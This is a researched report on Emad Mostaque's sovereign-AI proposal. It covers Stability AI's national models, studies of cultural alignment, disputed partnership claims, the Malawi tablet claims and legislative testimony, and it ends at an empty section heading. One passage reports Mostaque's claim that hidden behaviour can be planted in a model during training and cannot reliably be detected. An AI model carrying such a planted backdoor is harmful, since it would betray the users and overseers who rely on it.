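# Emad Mostaque's proposal that every country have its own AI model

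## What Mostaque proposes and why

Emad Mostaque, a British-Bangladeshi businessman, has argued since 2022 that every country should have its own AI model, trained on data that represents its language, law, institutions and culture. Mostaque studied mathematics and computer science at Oxford, managed hedge funds, and in late 2020 co-founded Stability AI, a London company that gave computing time and money to open AI projects. The company became famous in August 2022 with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. Academic researchers in Munich and Heidelberg had developed the underlying method, and Stability supplied the computing power. Mostaque resigned as chief executive on 23 March 2024. He said he wanted to work on decentralised AI, but several news outlets reported that investors had pushed him out. He now runs Intelligent Internet, a company that promotes a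 network of national computing centres.

Mostaque's proposal is part of a wider debate about sovereign AI, meaning a country's ability to run and control the AI it depends on. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) defines it as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions about AI, well short of self-sufficiency. People disagree about whether sovereignty covers data, models, chips or all three. Mostaque wants countries to control all three, but he emphasizes data most.

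### How a model is made

Developers build a model in stages. In the first and most expensive stage, they produce a base model by having a computer process an enormous body of text or images and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the material well. The developers, or anyone else who has the weights, can then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset.

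Adapting an existing model costs much less than training a new one. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI*, a December 2024 podcast interview with Nathan Labenz, Mostaque estimated that the computing for one large version of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, cost about $40 million. He said turning it into an Arabic version would cost $100,000 to $200,000. These are rough figures, but if they are close, a country that cannot afford to train a base model can still afford to adapt one.

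A model has open weights if anyone can download its weights and run it on their own machines. It has open data if its developers also publish its training data. Meta's Llama and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, have open weights but closed data. A ministry could install either and keep it running whatever Meta or Alibaba did next, but its staff could not find out what the model was trained on. Mostaque thinks this matters a good deal because, he told Labenz, someone can plant hidden behaviour in a model during training, and nobody has found a reliable way to detect it or remove it through further training.

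### The proposal

Mostaque's proposal begins with a curated national dataset. In a November 2022 interview with Lukas Biewald on a Weights & Biases podcast, he said he was talking to governments about the archives of national broadcasters. These were better structured than text collected from the web, and the public had already paid for them. Two years later he gave the example of a health model for Mexico, and he said the data for it was in Mexico's medical textbooks.

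An open model would then learn from the dataset. As he described it to Labenz, one organisation would train a base model containing common knowledge. Others would add specialist datasets for fields such as medicine, and each country would add its own, giving models for Mexican law, Indonesian accounting or Japanese medicine. Everything would be released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it without asking. Control would stay local, so the people of Bangladesh, for instance, would decide what goes into the dataset that teaches Bangladeshi children. A national computing centre, which he calls a hypernode and this report calls a national node, would keep the country's datasets up to date and serve the models to its people.

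Mostaque intends these models for schools, hospitals and government offices, and he does not think a country needs the strongest model available for them. He told Labenz that most work resembles that of a cook who follows recipes, which existing models already did well. Inventing new recipes could be left to the expensive systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### From the Malawi model to national champions

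Mostaque had already described a looser version of the idea in his 2022 interview with Biewald. He imagined a tablet with an AI tutor that would teach Malawian children and learn from them. The record of their lessons would capture the local culture and be used to build a "Malawi model". He expected Stability to become a services company within a few years, building models for Indians and Filipinos.

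In January 2023 Mostaque was talking mainly about access. He predicted in a Sifted interview, *OpenAI’s actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque* (Smith, 2023), that people in India and Thailand would "most likely use our models" instead of those of gated private companies. Open weights would have let them use the models without Stability's permission, but a London company would still have designed those models.

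A month later, Mostaque was describing the models as national. In No Priors' *How can we make sure that everyone has access to AI?* (2023), a podcast with the investors Sarah Guo and Elad Gil, he asked who was building "the Japan model, or the India model" and answered that Stability was. Under his proposal, base models would be public infrastructure, some international and some national, and private firms would compete over the later stages of training. He thought combining separate models would work better than building a single multilingual one. In May 2023 he presented much the same idea as a safety measure. Newsio's *Artificial intelligence will get 'crazier and crazier' without controls* quoted him calling for datasets or models that "reflect the diversity of humanity", which he expected to be safer than models trained on more or less the whole internet.

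By the time he spoke to Labenz in December 2024, he had left Stability, and his plan was now for one entity to train the base model and for countries to fine-tune it. A new digital currency would help pay for the computers. His terms changed again in 2026. On the podcast /brainpower that May, in *The Founder of Intelligent Internet (ii.inc) has a 50% P(Doom)* (2026), he described an open-source system for "sovereign AI" and locally owned companies called state champions. In July, in Issa's *AI Will END Democracy, And We Aren’t Going To Stop it* (2026), he proposed collectively owned AI utilities called national champions. He also predicted there that AI would be running every country within 30 to 40 years, which would make the question of who trains a government's AI much more serious than it looked in 2022.

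Mostaque has consistently proposed data that represents a population, models that people can run for themselves, and education and health as the main uses. His plan for who does the work has changed most. In 2023 he wanted Stability's staff inside governments' data centres, training "big models for nations". By late 2024, under his plan, a country needed only to adapt a shared base model. His demands for openness also grew stricter. He told Biewald that not everything had to be open source so long as the standard models were, and at the time Stability was planning closed models for private clients. Two years later he wanted the training data published as well, at least for any model that a public service relies on.

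### Four arguments

Mostaque seldom lays out his reasons in order, but four arguments recur in these interviews.

One of Mostaque's reasons for national models is that a model's values depend on where it is made. He argues that a model's behaviour comes from its training data ("you are what you eat", he told Labenz), and most of the leading models come from California. He contrasted Californian ethics with Chinese, Muslim and Jewish ones. On his argument, a country that uses a Californian model in its schools and ministries imports Californian values, and it needs a model trained on its own data to avoid this.

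The premise about California is out of date. By Mostaque's own account, China's Qwen models were the most downloaded on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, by the end of 2024, so the worry now has to be about foreign values in general. He also told Labenz that there was not much difference between Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-4, meaning that their architectures were nearly identical and only the data set them apart. But if a Chinese model and two American ones behave much alike, the country of origin may matter less than he supposes. Mostaque does not think a model's values come only from data. He worries just as much about what a company is optimising for, which a national dataset would not change. His usual example is advertising, which he regards as manipulation.

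Mostaque also argues that a country needs models it can run without anyone's permission, because public services will come to depend on AI and a foreign supplier can cut a country off. He told Guo and Gil that some companies had refused him access to their models during a 2020 project on COVID-19 research. His first public example was Ukraine, where people could not use ChatGPT when he spoke to Smith. He called this "fundamentally wrong", since a country under attack was losing access to creative tools. ChatGPT was also unavailable in China, Russia, Afghanistan, Belarus, Venezuela and Iran. OpenAI replied that conditions in certain countries made it difficult or impossible to offer its technology in a way consistent with its mission, and that it was working to add more locations.

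In 2026, Mostaque gave Issa a newer example. He said that Fable, an Anthropic model, had just returned after an 18-day absence and that the US government had been behind its withdrawal. He also imagined governments licensing AI, so that users might have to convince a machine of their patriotism to get a permit. In *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*, Stan (2026) reported that George Williamson, head of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, also wants his country to have its own AI because it could lose access to the models it relies on.

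This is probably the strongest of the four arguments, because the interruptions it warns of have already happened. But it is an argument for open weights and domestic computers. A health ministry running a downloaded copy of Qwen on its own machines would be safe from a cut-off, even if the model had not been trained on that country's law. A foreign developer could still stop publishing new versions.

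Mostaque argues that public services should use only AI models whose training data is open. An AI that helps to diagnose patients or assess policies affects people who never chose it, and he thinks they deserve to know what shaped its advice. Nobody can yet work that out from a model's weights, and the training data is the one thing outsiders can check. He would legally require transparent data for any AI that takes part in decisions in a regulated industry. He has already seen outsiders inspect training data this way. LAION, a volunteer group, had published the image collection behind Stable Diffusion, and people soon went through it and complained about what they found.

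Published data isn't necessarily national, though, and some national data is hard to release. A model could learn a great deal about how people in a country live from patients' records and children's schoolwork, but this is also the data a government has most reason to keep private. Mostaque mentioned personal information to Labenz only in passing. Textbooks and broadcast archives are easier to release, but they show what institutions say about a country, which can differ from how its people behave.

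Mostaque also argues that countries need AI to stay competitive. A country's output used to depend on its factories, roads and number of graduates, but AI is starting to do graduates' work. He therefore expects output to depend on how much computing capacity a country can turn into useful models, which he calls its "intelligent capital stock", and says governments should invest in it as they did in 5G mobile networks. This argument fits poorly with the rest of his plan. He told Labenz that a few thousand H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chips he uses as his unit of capacity, would be enough for a reasonably sized nation, because good-enough models suffice for schools and clinics. But he also said that the more a country spends, the more competitive it will be. If that is true, a modest national node may serve the public well and still leave the economy behind. A country that bought more computers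 to compete could also just as well use them to run someone else's model.

### National data and safety

Only the argument about values gives a country a reason to collect data specific to itself. Mostaque treats this argument as part of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He expects the most valuable systems to be those that make or support decisions, and he asked Labenz how such a system could account for what people in Mississippi, Malawi or Mumbai want if nobody had mapped their culture. Of these places, only Malawi is a country, and the reasoning applies just as well to regions, cities and religious communities. A single national dataset could obscure the differences among these groups much as a global one does.

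Mostaque's second reason is more speculative. In 2023 he suggested to Guo and Gil that artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as people in all areas, might come from millions of models that reflect different groups and work together. He thought this was more likely to end well than training one enormous model and trying to control it. In the same conversation he conceded that small models might be safe individually but unsafe together, and that nobody knew. He puts the chance that AI ends in catastrophe at 50%.

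Labenz asked Mostaque whether his hopes for safety rested on open data. "Necessary, but not sufficient," he answered. He said open data would probably make models easier to interpret, but no one had worked out interpretability. Mostaque had also said that developers who do not want a model to know about biological or nuclear weapons should leave the subject out of its training data. Labenz later asked whether a capable model would fill in the gap by reasoning. Mostaque accepted that a strong reasoning model, given enough documents to read, could work out just about anything. He also allowed that things might be different once a model acts on its own and browses the internet. That exception is large because it would cover even a health assistant that looks up new research online, however carefully a ministry had chosen the training data.

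### Jensen Huang's version

The best-known statement of a similar idea came from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024. Caulfield, in *NVIDIA CEO*, a post on Nvidia's blog, reported his claim that every country needs to own the production of its intelligence. Huang said that if he led a developing nation, he would first put its language and cultural data into its own large language model, and that this was neither very costly nor very hard. Mostaque had been saying much of this for over a year. But in the reported remarks Huang spoke only of owning data, not of publishing it, so a closed model under state control would fit his description but not Mostaque's.

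Mostaque and Huang both had something to sell. Nvidia makes the chips that train and run these models, and on the day of Huang's talk a subsidiary of Dubai's electricity and water authority announced that it would build a data centre with the company. In 2023 Mostaque was offering to train the models, and he told Guo and Gil that national models would let Stability draw on governments' infrastructure budgets. By the end of 2024 he was preparing a digital coin that a government could buy as a reserve, with the money funding a computing cluster in its country. He was planning those clusters around H100 chips, so a country that took his advice would also have been buying from Nvidia.

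## National models at Stability AI, and whether local data gives local values

Mostaque originally expected Stability AI to build the national models. imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque* transcribes an October 2022 session in which he answered questions from Stable Diffusion users. Asked where the company would be in five years, he said he wanted AI subsidiaries "in every single country", with open models for each. He said Stability would list on a stock exchange and the public would eventually own it. He also said country-level models were coming "very soon" and gave Polyglot, a Korean language model, as an early example. Polyglot came from EleutherAI, a research community that Stability supported.

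Mostaque named several other countries over the following months. A founder profile by the financial company Mercury mentioned possible subsidiaries for India or Kenya, whose models would learn from academic papers and national broadcasts. Notes on a 2023 Moonshots podcast interview, *Why AI Matters And How To Deal With The Coming Change*, list a model for Indonesia alongside those he had already announced for Japan and India.

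His most concrete plan for India was a film deal. He told No Priors that Stability was training video models on hundreds of Bollywood films, soon to be thousands, under an exclusive licence from the media company Eros. He had earlier told Weights & Biases that a Bollywood music model built on Eros's catalogue did not need to be open source. He described a national model as one that a country's people can run and inspect, and a private entertainment model would not have met that description. Stability does not appear to have released a national language model for India or Indonesia.

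The plan went furthest in Japan, where Stability had a local arm with its own research team. But that arm was part of a London company. Stability had not listed on a stock exchange by the time Mostaque resigned in March 2024, after what Fortune (2024) described as waves of senior staff departures. He kept the idea of locally owned companies in his later plans for national champions.

### The Japanese models

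Stability released its first Japanese language model, Japanese StableLM Alpha, in August 2023. The team trained the model, which has 7 billion weights, from scratch on about 750 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Stability AI's *Japanese-StableLM-Base-Alpha-7B*, the technical description published with the model, lists training data from Wikipedia, three collections of Japanese web text and RedPajama, a large public dataset. The team also used some datasets of its own and some that volunteers helped gather.

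Stability AI's *Japanese StableLM, Marking Entry into International Language Model Market* reported an average score of 54.71 over eight tasks for a version tuned to follow instructions, which the company said was far ahead of other Japanese models. The tasks, which included classifying sentences, answering questions and summarising, measured how well the model handled Japanese, not whether it shared Japanese values. Anyone could use the base model commercially, but Stability AI's *Access Japanese StableLM Instruct Alpha* (2023) put the instruction-following version under a research licence, so a Japanese school or hospital could not simply have adopted it.

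Three months later the company changed its method. Stability AI's *Introducing Japanese Stable LM Beta* (2023) announced six models based on Meta's Llama 2, the largest with 70 billion weights. The team trained Llama 2 further on about 100 billion tokens of Japanese and English, again mainly from the web. It also added around 20,000 Japanese words to the vocabulary of two of the models, roughly doubling how fast they wrote Japanese. Stability said the 70-billion-weight model was the largest open Japanese-specific model it knew of.

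Building on Llama 2 gave Stability a much larger model but weakened the case for calling the result national. Llama 2's training data is not public, so people in Japan could inspect the text Stability added but not the data Llama 2 was originally trained on. Stability AI's *Japanese-StableLM-Base-Beta-70B* specifies that they also had to accept Meta's licence terms. The team taught the models to follow instructions using public datasets, including one from Databricks and one from Anthropic, both American companies. This stage shapes how a model responds to people, so it may affect the values users encounter at least as much as the Japanese web text does.

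Two other releases also started from existing models. Stability AI's *Japanese Stable LM Base Gamma 7B* describes a smaller language model built on one from the French company Mistral AI. Stability AI's *Japanese Stable Diffusion XL* describes an image model that takes Japanese prompts. The team adjusted Stability's general image model, SDXL 1.0, by changing relatively few of its weights to keep the original's versatility. The description gives no benchmark scores and does not identify the training images.

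| Model | Released | Starting point | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese StableLM Alpha, 7 billion weights | August 2023 | None (trained from scratch) | About 750 billion tokens | Apache 2.0 for the base model; research only for the instruction-following one |
| Japanese Stable LM Beta, up to 70 billion weights | November 2023 | Meta's Llama 2 | About 100 billion further tokens | Llama 2 licence for the 70-billion base model |
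| Japanese Stable LM Gamma, 7 billion weights | 2023 | Mistral 7B | About 100 billion further tokens | Apache 2.0 |
| Japanese Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | Stability's SDXL 1.0 | Not stated | Stability's community licence |

Stability quickly delivered working Japanese models. But the listed sources for the language models are mostly Wikipedia and web crawls, not the broadcasters' archives and other carefully chosen national material Mostaque had talked about. The team selected text by language, which is a fair stand-in for country in Japan's case. This would work less well for India, which has many languages, or for Arab countries, which share one.

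Stability made its Arabic model for a language rather than a country, so a Moroccan and an Iraqi would get the same one. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024), published nine months after Mostaque left, describes a model with 1.6 billion weights, adapted from the company's Stable LM 2. On several Arabic benchmarks it matched models up to eight times its size. Its developers warned that there were few good Arabic tests and that translating English ones could introduce unwanted biases.

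### The salaryman prompt

Image models illustrate Mostaque's claim about culture. In September 2022, rinna, a Japanese company separate from Stability, released a Japanese version of Stable Diffusion. To explain why Japan needed its own version, rinna used the example of "salaryman", a Japanese word borrowed from English that means an office worker, typically a man in a suit. One of the model's two developers, Makoto Shing, later worked on Stability's Japanese models.

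Stable Diffusion has a text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, and an image generator, which turns those numbers into a picture. *Japanese Stable Diffusion* describes how the company rinna retrained the two parts in stages. It first trained a new text encoder for Japanese and left the image generator unchanged. The original software split the prompt "salary man, oil painting", written in Japanese, into 12 meaningless fragments. rinna's software split it into five pieces, with "salaryman" as a single word. With the new encoder, the model's picture matched the prompt, but the businessman in it had a Western face.

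In the second stage, rinna trained both parts together, and the same prompt then produced a businessman with a Japanese face. According to rinna's *Japanese Stable Diffusion Model Card*, the training data was about 100 million images with Japanese captions. This was a twentieth the size of the original dataset, so rinna adapted Stable Diffusion instead of training a new model from scratch.

Comparing the two stages is more useful than comparing rinna's version with the original, because rinna prompted the original in English. The Japanese prompt was the same at both stages, so the change of face suggests that a model's ability to process a language is partly separate from its ability to depict the society that speaks it, and that local images can supply the latter. This supports Mostaque's view that a model's defaults come from its data.

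However, this is only one prompt, and rinna chose which pictures to publish. An image generator produces a different picture each time it runs, so a proper test would count faces over hundreds of runs and many prompts. It would also include asking the original model for a Japanese office worker, since users have less need of a new model if they can get the same picture by adding one word. The face in the painting also isn't evidence of the model's values, such as what its output would imply about overtime, marriage or obedience to a boss.

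rinna was open about a further problem. Its model worked much worse with prompts in other languages, and the company warned that it probably took too little account of communities that use them. For people in Japan whose first language is Portuguese or Chinese, the Japanese version could be a worse fit than the original.

### Comparing models with national surveys

Researchers usually test a model's values by giving it questions from a large opinion survey and measuring how far its answers are from those of the respondents. The most direct test of national models comes from India. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Culturally Distant*, compared five models built for Indian languages with five global ones. They used two measures of values, both based on international surveys, and two tests of knowledge about everyday customs.

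The Indian models were no closer to Indian norms than the global models were on any of the four tests. An average American's values matched Indians' values better than any of the Indian models' did. Training on regional data did not improve the models' understanding of culture and may have made it harder to retrieve what they had already learned. Agarwal and colleagues blamed a shortage of good, untranslated material rooted in Indian life.

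Mostaque could reply that these developers used whatever text was available, as Stability did in Japan, and that the result shows why countries should build proper datasets first. He may be right, but he would be conceding that the models built so far do not support his claim. He would need to show that a curated dataset changes the answers, and Stability never published such a test for its Japanese models.

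A comparison of two countries, Egypt and the United States, offers some evidence in his favour. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024) had several models answer a survey in the role of real respondents from each country, in both Arabic and English. The models came closer to people's actual answers when the questions were in the country's main language, and also when the models' training data contained a better mix of the languages used there.

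A much cheaper option is to tell a general model which country to answer for. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) tested this on five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, using ten questions from surveys that cover 107 countries and territories. Without any instruction, all five models gave answers resembling those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then told each model to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. This brought the three newest models' answers closer to the national survey results for 71 to 81% of the countries and territories.

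This is a large effect for one sentence, and it required no new data or training. A country that wanted only a closer match to its average citizen should probably try it before paying for a model. But the instruction did not help, or made the match worse, for the other 19 to 29%. Agarwal and colleagues also found that such prompts did little for India. Even when the instruction helps, the model's answers can still be far from the average citizen's. Users also have to know to add the instruction, or trust a supplier to add it. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

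The measurements may be less reliable than these percentages suggest. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that leading models' apparent cultural values shifted considerably when only the format of the questions changed. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its agreement on others, and instructions to adopt a culture's viewpoint had erratic effects. If these findings hold, a government could choose a test that made its national model look local. The Indian result is somewhat less vulnerable to this objection because it held across four tests.

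Together, the studies give little reason to expect that training a model on local text is enough to give it local values. The strongest argument for such training is still language ability. Stability's Japanese models wrote Japanese better and faster, which a public service needs whatever values its model has.

### Who decides what goes into the dataset

A model that matched a national survey perfectly would still represent only the average respondent. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that models did worst when standing in for people from under-represented groups and when the subject was sensitive, such as social values. A national dataset could make this worse. Most of its text would come from the majority, and much of the best-organised material, including the broadcast archives Mostaque wanted, comes from institutions that the state funds or controls. A government could present the dataset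 as the nation's culture while leaving out a minority's language or the government's own past crimes.

Mostaque's general view of what content to allow does not remove this danger. "My view is basically if it's legal, then it should be allowed," he told the Stable Diffusion users in 2022. He was talking about images, and he favoured leaving the rest to "localised ethics and morality". This approach protects people from the preferences of a company in London or California, but it does much less for people who object to their own government's laws.

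His main safeguard is openness. When Weights & Biases asked why he wanted stricter rules for large closed models than for small open ones, he answered that with open models "everyone can check it". As an example, he said people were already asking whether artists whose work was in Stable Diffusion's training data would be paid. A year later, in Moonshots' *Who Will Govern the Future of AGI?* (2023), he called for standards for training data similar to those for food ingredients. The comparison is useful for some purposes. For example, a minority group could search a published dataset for its own language, find almost nothing, and use that as evidence for a complaint.

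But Stable Diffusion's critics could complain safely and in public. Where a government punishes criticism, publishing the dataset may help foreign researchers more than the people it misrepresents. Even in a freer country, checking 100 billion tokens takes skill and computing power, and critics still need a way to make the dataset's owners change it. An ingredients list is also useful partly because people know roughly what sugar does to them, whereas researchers usually cannot tell which documents led a model to give a particular answer.

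Mostaque also told Weights & Biases that communities could split over what data to include, and that people who lost such an argument could take the open model and develop their own version. Biewald objected that Stability controlled the computing power, so dissenters would have to ask it for access. Mostaque agreed, and said he wanted these communities to get independent access to computers. The same problem would arise in a country with one national node, where a religious minority that wanted to retrain the national model might have to request computing power from the organisation that had left the minority out.

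## The partnerships he claimed with governments and UN bodies

Stability could train and publish its Japanese models without any government's help, but a national model for schools or hospitals needs a government to adopt it. While he ran Stability, Mostaque often spoke as if governments had already agreed to work with him. In February 2023 he told the podcast No Priors that he was helping several nations build some of the fastest computers in the world, and that Stability had access to more computing power than Microsoft or Google. He did not name the nations, which makes the claim hard to check. Journalists later contacted other partners he had named.

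### The Forbes investigation

PetaPixel's *So Many Things Don't Add Up* (2023) summarises a June 2023 Forbes investigation into Mostaque by Kenrick Cai and Iain Martin, who interviewed more than 30 people, including investors and former Stability employees. When pitching to investors, Mostaque had listed as partners UNESCO, the World Health Organization, the World Bank and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that is not part of the UN. Three of the four told Forbes they had no record of a partnership with Stability. UNESCO said its only association with the company was a Covid-19 data initiative from Stability's earliest days. Forbes also found his claim of a partnership with Malawi's government unsubstantiated.

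In a blog post, "On Setting the Record Straight", Mostaque responded to the charge about international bodies by saying he had worked with them through the data initiative, Collective and Augmented Intelligence Against COVID-19 (CAIAC). PetaPixel wrongly reported that the post did not respond to this charge.

Forbes accused Mostaque of exaggerating other relationships too. His investor material presented the image generator Midjourney as part of Stability's "ecosystem", but Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said Mostaque had made only a very small donation. Mostaque answered that he and Holz had discussed creating Midjourney together and that his presentations had always called it independent. He had also claimed an 80% discount from Amazon's cloud business. A Stability spokesperson said there was no special deal, and three former employees said Amazon had threatened to cut the company off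 over millions of dollars in unpaid bills. Mostaque replied that Amazon had built a computing cluster to Stability's requirements and that the payment problems were over.

Björn Ommer, who led the research behind Stable Diffusion, said Stability had "jumped on this wagon only later on". Mostaque pointed to public statements that described Stability as a collaborator alongside Ommer's group. His education was also disputed. Forbes reported that he did not have a master's degree from Oxford, and he said he had not yet collected either of his degrees because he had missed his graduation ceremony.

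In most of these business disputes, as with CAIAC, there was a real connection, and people disagreed about how substantial it was.

### What CAIAC was

The Future Society, a think tank, and Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) launched CAIAC in July 2020 to organise pandemic research for governments, with support from UNESCO and a charitable foundation. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's launch release, *New Global Alliance Takes On Complex COVID-19 Data*, lists stability.ai as one of six technology companies working with the founders, as does VentureBeat's *The Future Society, UNESCO, and others announce partnership* (2020). So Stability did work on a project with UN support, as Mostaque said. The launch came a few months before the date usually given for the company's founding. One of CAIAC's organisers called Stability a "GovTech US startup", which was a very different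 business from the one that became famous in 2022.

Stanford HAI's *Connecting Policymakers to COVID-19 Data, Research, and Insights* (2020) described UNESCO as a partner, the World Bank as an adviser and the WHO as a client. The OECD's link to CAIAC was the weakest. Its AI website carried an article, *Collective and Augmented Intelligence Against COVID-19*, in which one of CAIAC's organisers said the project followed the OECD's principles for AI and hoped to coordinate future work with the organisation.

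| Body | Role in CAIAC | What it told Forbes in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Partner and supporter | No association with Stability beyond the Covid-19 initiative |
| World Bank | Adviser | No record of a partnership with Stability |
| WHO | Client | No record of a partnership with Stability |
| OECD | Published an article about the project | No record of a partnership with Stability |

These bodies were dealing with an alliance in which Stability was one of several technology suppliers. Mostaque told No Priors that he had set up the initiative himself, with the World Bank, UNESCO and others. His personal role may well have been larger than the launch release suggests, since the article on the OECD's site lists stability.ai first among CAIAC's champions. Even so, an investor who saw the WHO listed as a partner would reasonably have expected it to have an agreement with Stability, but the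 WHO had no record of one.

CAIAC also had little to do with national models. Its staff interviewed experts, used software to pick out important names and terms from the transcripts, and added any documents the experts recommended. Policymakers were then supposed to search the results for what was known about topics such as contact tracing or false information. Axios' *A new AI tool to fight the coronavirus* (2020) reported that a decision-making tool would be ready within six to eight weeks. Early on, the website required a password and was closed to the public, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 things to know about this private coronavirus data website*. The organiser later counted 13,865 researchers' notes, based on 530 web addresses and 146 PDFs. The project failed to launch, and Mostaque told No Priors that he had hit an "institutional wall".

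### Tablets in Malawi

Mostaque's claims about Malawi are more specific and easier to check. In February 2023, he told the No Priors podcast, "Right now, we're deploying four million tablets to every child in Malawi." He hoped to reach hundreds of millions of children by the following year, and to provide healthcare as well as education. He was certain that the resulting system would outperform anything in the West within five years, by early 2028.

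Malawi does have a national tablet programme, called BEFIT, but it belongs to the government, which uses it to teach reading and arithmetic in the first four years of primary school. The government names its partners as the charity Imagine Worldwide, the software developer onebillion, the volunteering organisation VSO "and others". Stability could have been among the others, but there is no sign that it was. Mostaque's link seems to have been personal, since he described Imagine Worldwide on the No Priors podcast as "my co-founder's charity".

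His figure of four million is close to the number of children the programme is meant to reach. Imagine Worldwide's *BEFIT Project General Overview* (2023) gave a target of 3.5 million children in 5,800 schools, which has since risen to 3.8 million in 6,000. But the children share tablets. Rabana's *Edtech in Africa* (2024) put the average at five pupils per tablet per day, each using it for 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, the whole country would need about 760,000 tablets.

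The national rollout had not begun when Mostaque said he was deploying the tablets "right now". According to International Education News, it started in 500 schools in the 2023–24 school year. By February 2025 the programme was expanding to another 460 schools with 325,000 more pupils. Imagine Worldwide's *BEFIT Project General Overview* (2025) gives a total of just over 95,000 tablets for the first two years, about an eighth of what the country would need and just over 2% of the number Mostaque gave. Imagine Worldwide had also begun work in Sierra Leone and Tanzania by 2025, but its programmes were still far from reaching hundreds of millions of children.

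### What the tablet trials tested

Mostaque also told No Priors that children in refugee camps were learning literacy and numeracy in 13 months, on one hour a day, with "the most basic AI in the world". Earlier in the interview he had called the tablets "non-AI enhanced", which is closer to the truth, at least as most people now use the term AI. The tablets work offline and run onebillion's lessons, a complete curriculum in the local language. The software adjusts the level and pace to each child.

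There is good evidence that these lessons help. The Audacious Project's *Imagine Worldwide* (2025) reports nine randomised trials of the software, in which chance decides which children get the tablets so that researchers can fairly compare them with children who do not. MIT Solve's *Tablet-Based Learning for Refugee Children* reports significant gains in Imagine Worldwide's two trials among refugees, one in Malawi and one in Tanzania.

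The 13 months Mostaque mentioned matches a figure in the results of a two-year trial in Malawi. In an account for BOLD, a website about research on learning, the programme's backers reported that after 13 months at least 50% more children were meeting reading benchmarks and 70% were reaching the expected level in mathematics. These are large effects for a programme that costs less than $7 per child per year, but Mostaque made them sound larger. In mathematics, 30% of children had not reached the expected level, and if few children could read well at the start, a 50% increase would still leave most below the reading benchmarks.

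All nine trials used onebillion's software, which is not generative AI, so they provide little evidence about the AI tutor Mostaque imagined. Such a tutor might teach better than a fixed curriculum, or it might make mistakes that a seven-year-old could not spot. The trials offer some support for another part of his proposal, since they suggest that carefully prepared material in a country's own language can help children a great deal, although onebillion achieved this without a national model.

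Marketplace's *Malawi looks to tech to solve teacher shortage* (2025) reported that some people wanted the existing programme's money to go to more teachers, in a country where classes average 70 children. Mostaque had told No Priors that there was one teacher for every 400 children. Joshua Valletta, who runs the programme at the education ministry, answered that the tablets bring extra teaching and learning materials into schools. Imagine Worldwide also has to install solar panels at schools without electricity, provide secure storage and train teachers.

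An AI tutor would face all of these problems and some new ones. A tablet with no internet connection could not use a model in a distant data centre, so developers would need one small enough to run on a cheap device and good enough at Chichewa, the local language, to teach in it. When Forbes examined Stability's troubles in March 2024, an employee said that Mostaque sincerely wanted to transform the world and to train AI models for children in Malawi. "Was it practical? Absolutely not," the employee said, as quoted by Hamann (2024) in *Emad Mostaque, the AI Industry's Robin Hood?*. Hamann was kinder, describing Mostaque as an idealist who spent investors' money on free models for the public. Both could be right about his motives, but his statements about the tablets were still inaccurate, because in February 2023 he described a charity's future plan as something his own side was already doing.

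### What Stability asked lawmakers for

Stability put its views to American and British legislators several times in 2023, and could have used these occasions to ask for national models. In May, Mostaque sent the US Senate a paper for a hearing on AI oversight, arguing that the public should be able to scrutinise AI. Stability AI's *Advocating for Open Models in AI Oversight* quotes him as saying that open models and open datasets would help ensure that the United States "retains strategic leadership in critical AI capabilities". This appeal to national interest was odd from someone who wanted other countries to stop depending on American AI.

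Stability AI's paper for a House of Representatives hearing that month, *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, was mainly about copyright. The company argued that US law allowed it to train models on existing works, and promised to honour requests from artists who wanted theirs left out. It also said that datasets representing more cultures, languages and values could reduce bias. That was the closest the paper came to Mostaque's proposal, but a company could follow this advice by broadening one global dataset, without creating separate national ones.

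In September, Ben Brooks, Stability's head of public policy, gave evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Britain's parliament. He made a version of Mostaque's argument about control, which he called "strategic independence". The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records him saying that businesses and public agencies could either hand their data to a company on the other side of the globe or build on open models and keep both the data and the resulting system. He praised Abu Dhabi's government for funding what he considered the most powerful open language model, released the week before.

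When a member asked what the government should do over the next three years, Brooks said it should make open innovation and competition an official aim of AI policy, invest in research and computing for the whole industry, and settle the rules on training models with copyrighted work. He did not include a British national model, though his requests would have helped anyone who wanted to build one, since developers would need computers and a legal right to use British text. He also asked for more public computing "right here, right now", only seven months after Mostaque had said that Stability had more computing power available to it than Microsoft or Google.

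Another witness, Ian Hogarth, chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government had set up to assess the risks of advanced AI. He asked whether the state should feed sensitive taxpayer data into a model run by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, or into "a sovereign system that the UK Government control". But he also told the committee that companies such as Meta and Stability released open models partly for business reasons. He said nobody can recall an open model after its release, while a closed system has something closer to an off switch. He added that people had already adapted open image models to produce child sexual abuse material.

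Mostaque fears that foreigners could switch off a country's AI, while Hogarth was thinking of a model that turns out to be dangerous. Both risks are real. A country that runs its own copy of an open model reduces the first risk but increases the second, because it can switch off its own copy but not the copies that other people have downloaded.

Brooks replied that governments did not have to choose between open and closed models, and that developers could add safeguards at several stages. He conceded that open models can make it unclear who is responsible for preventing harm. One organisation, perhaps a government, might train a model, a second might adapt it, and a third might build the chatbot that people use. Mostaque's later plan would divide the work in much the same way.

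## The plan for national computing centres: design, cost and independence

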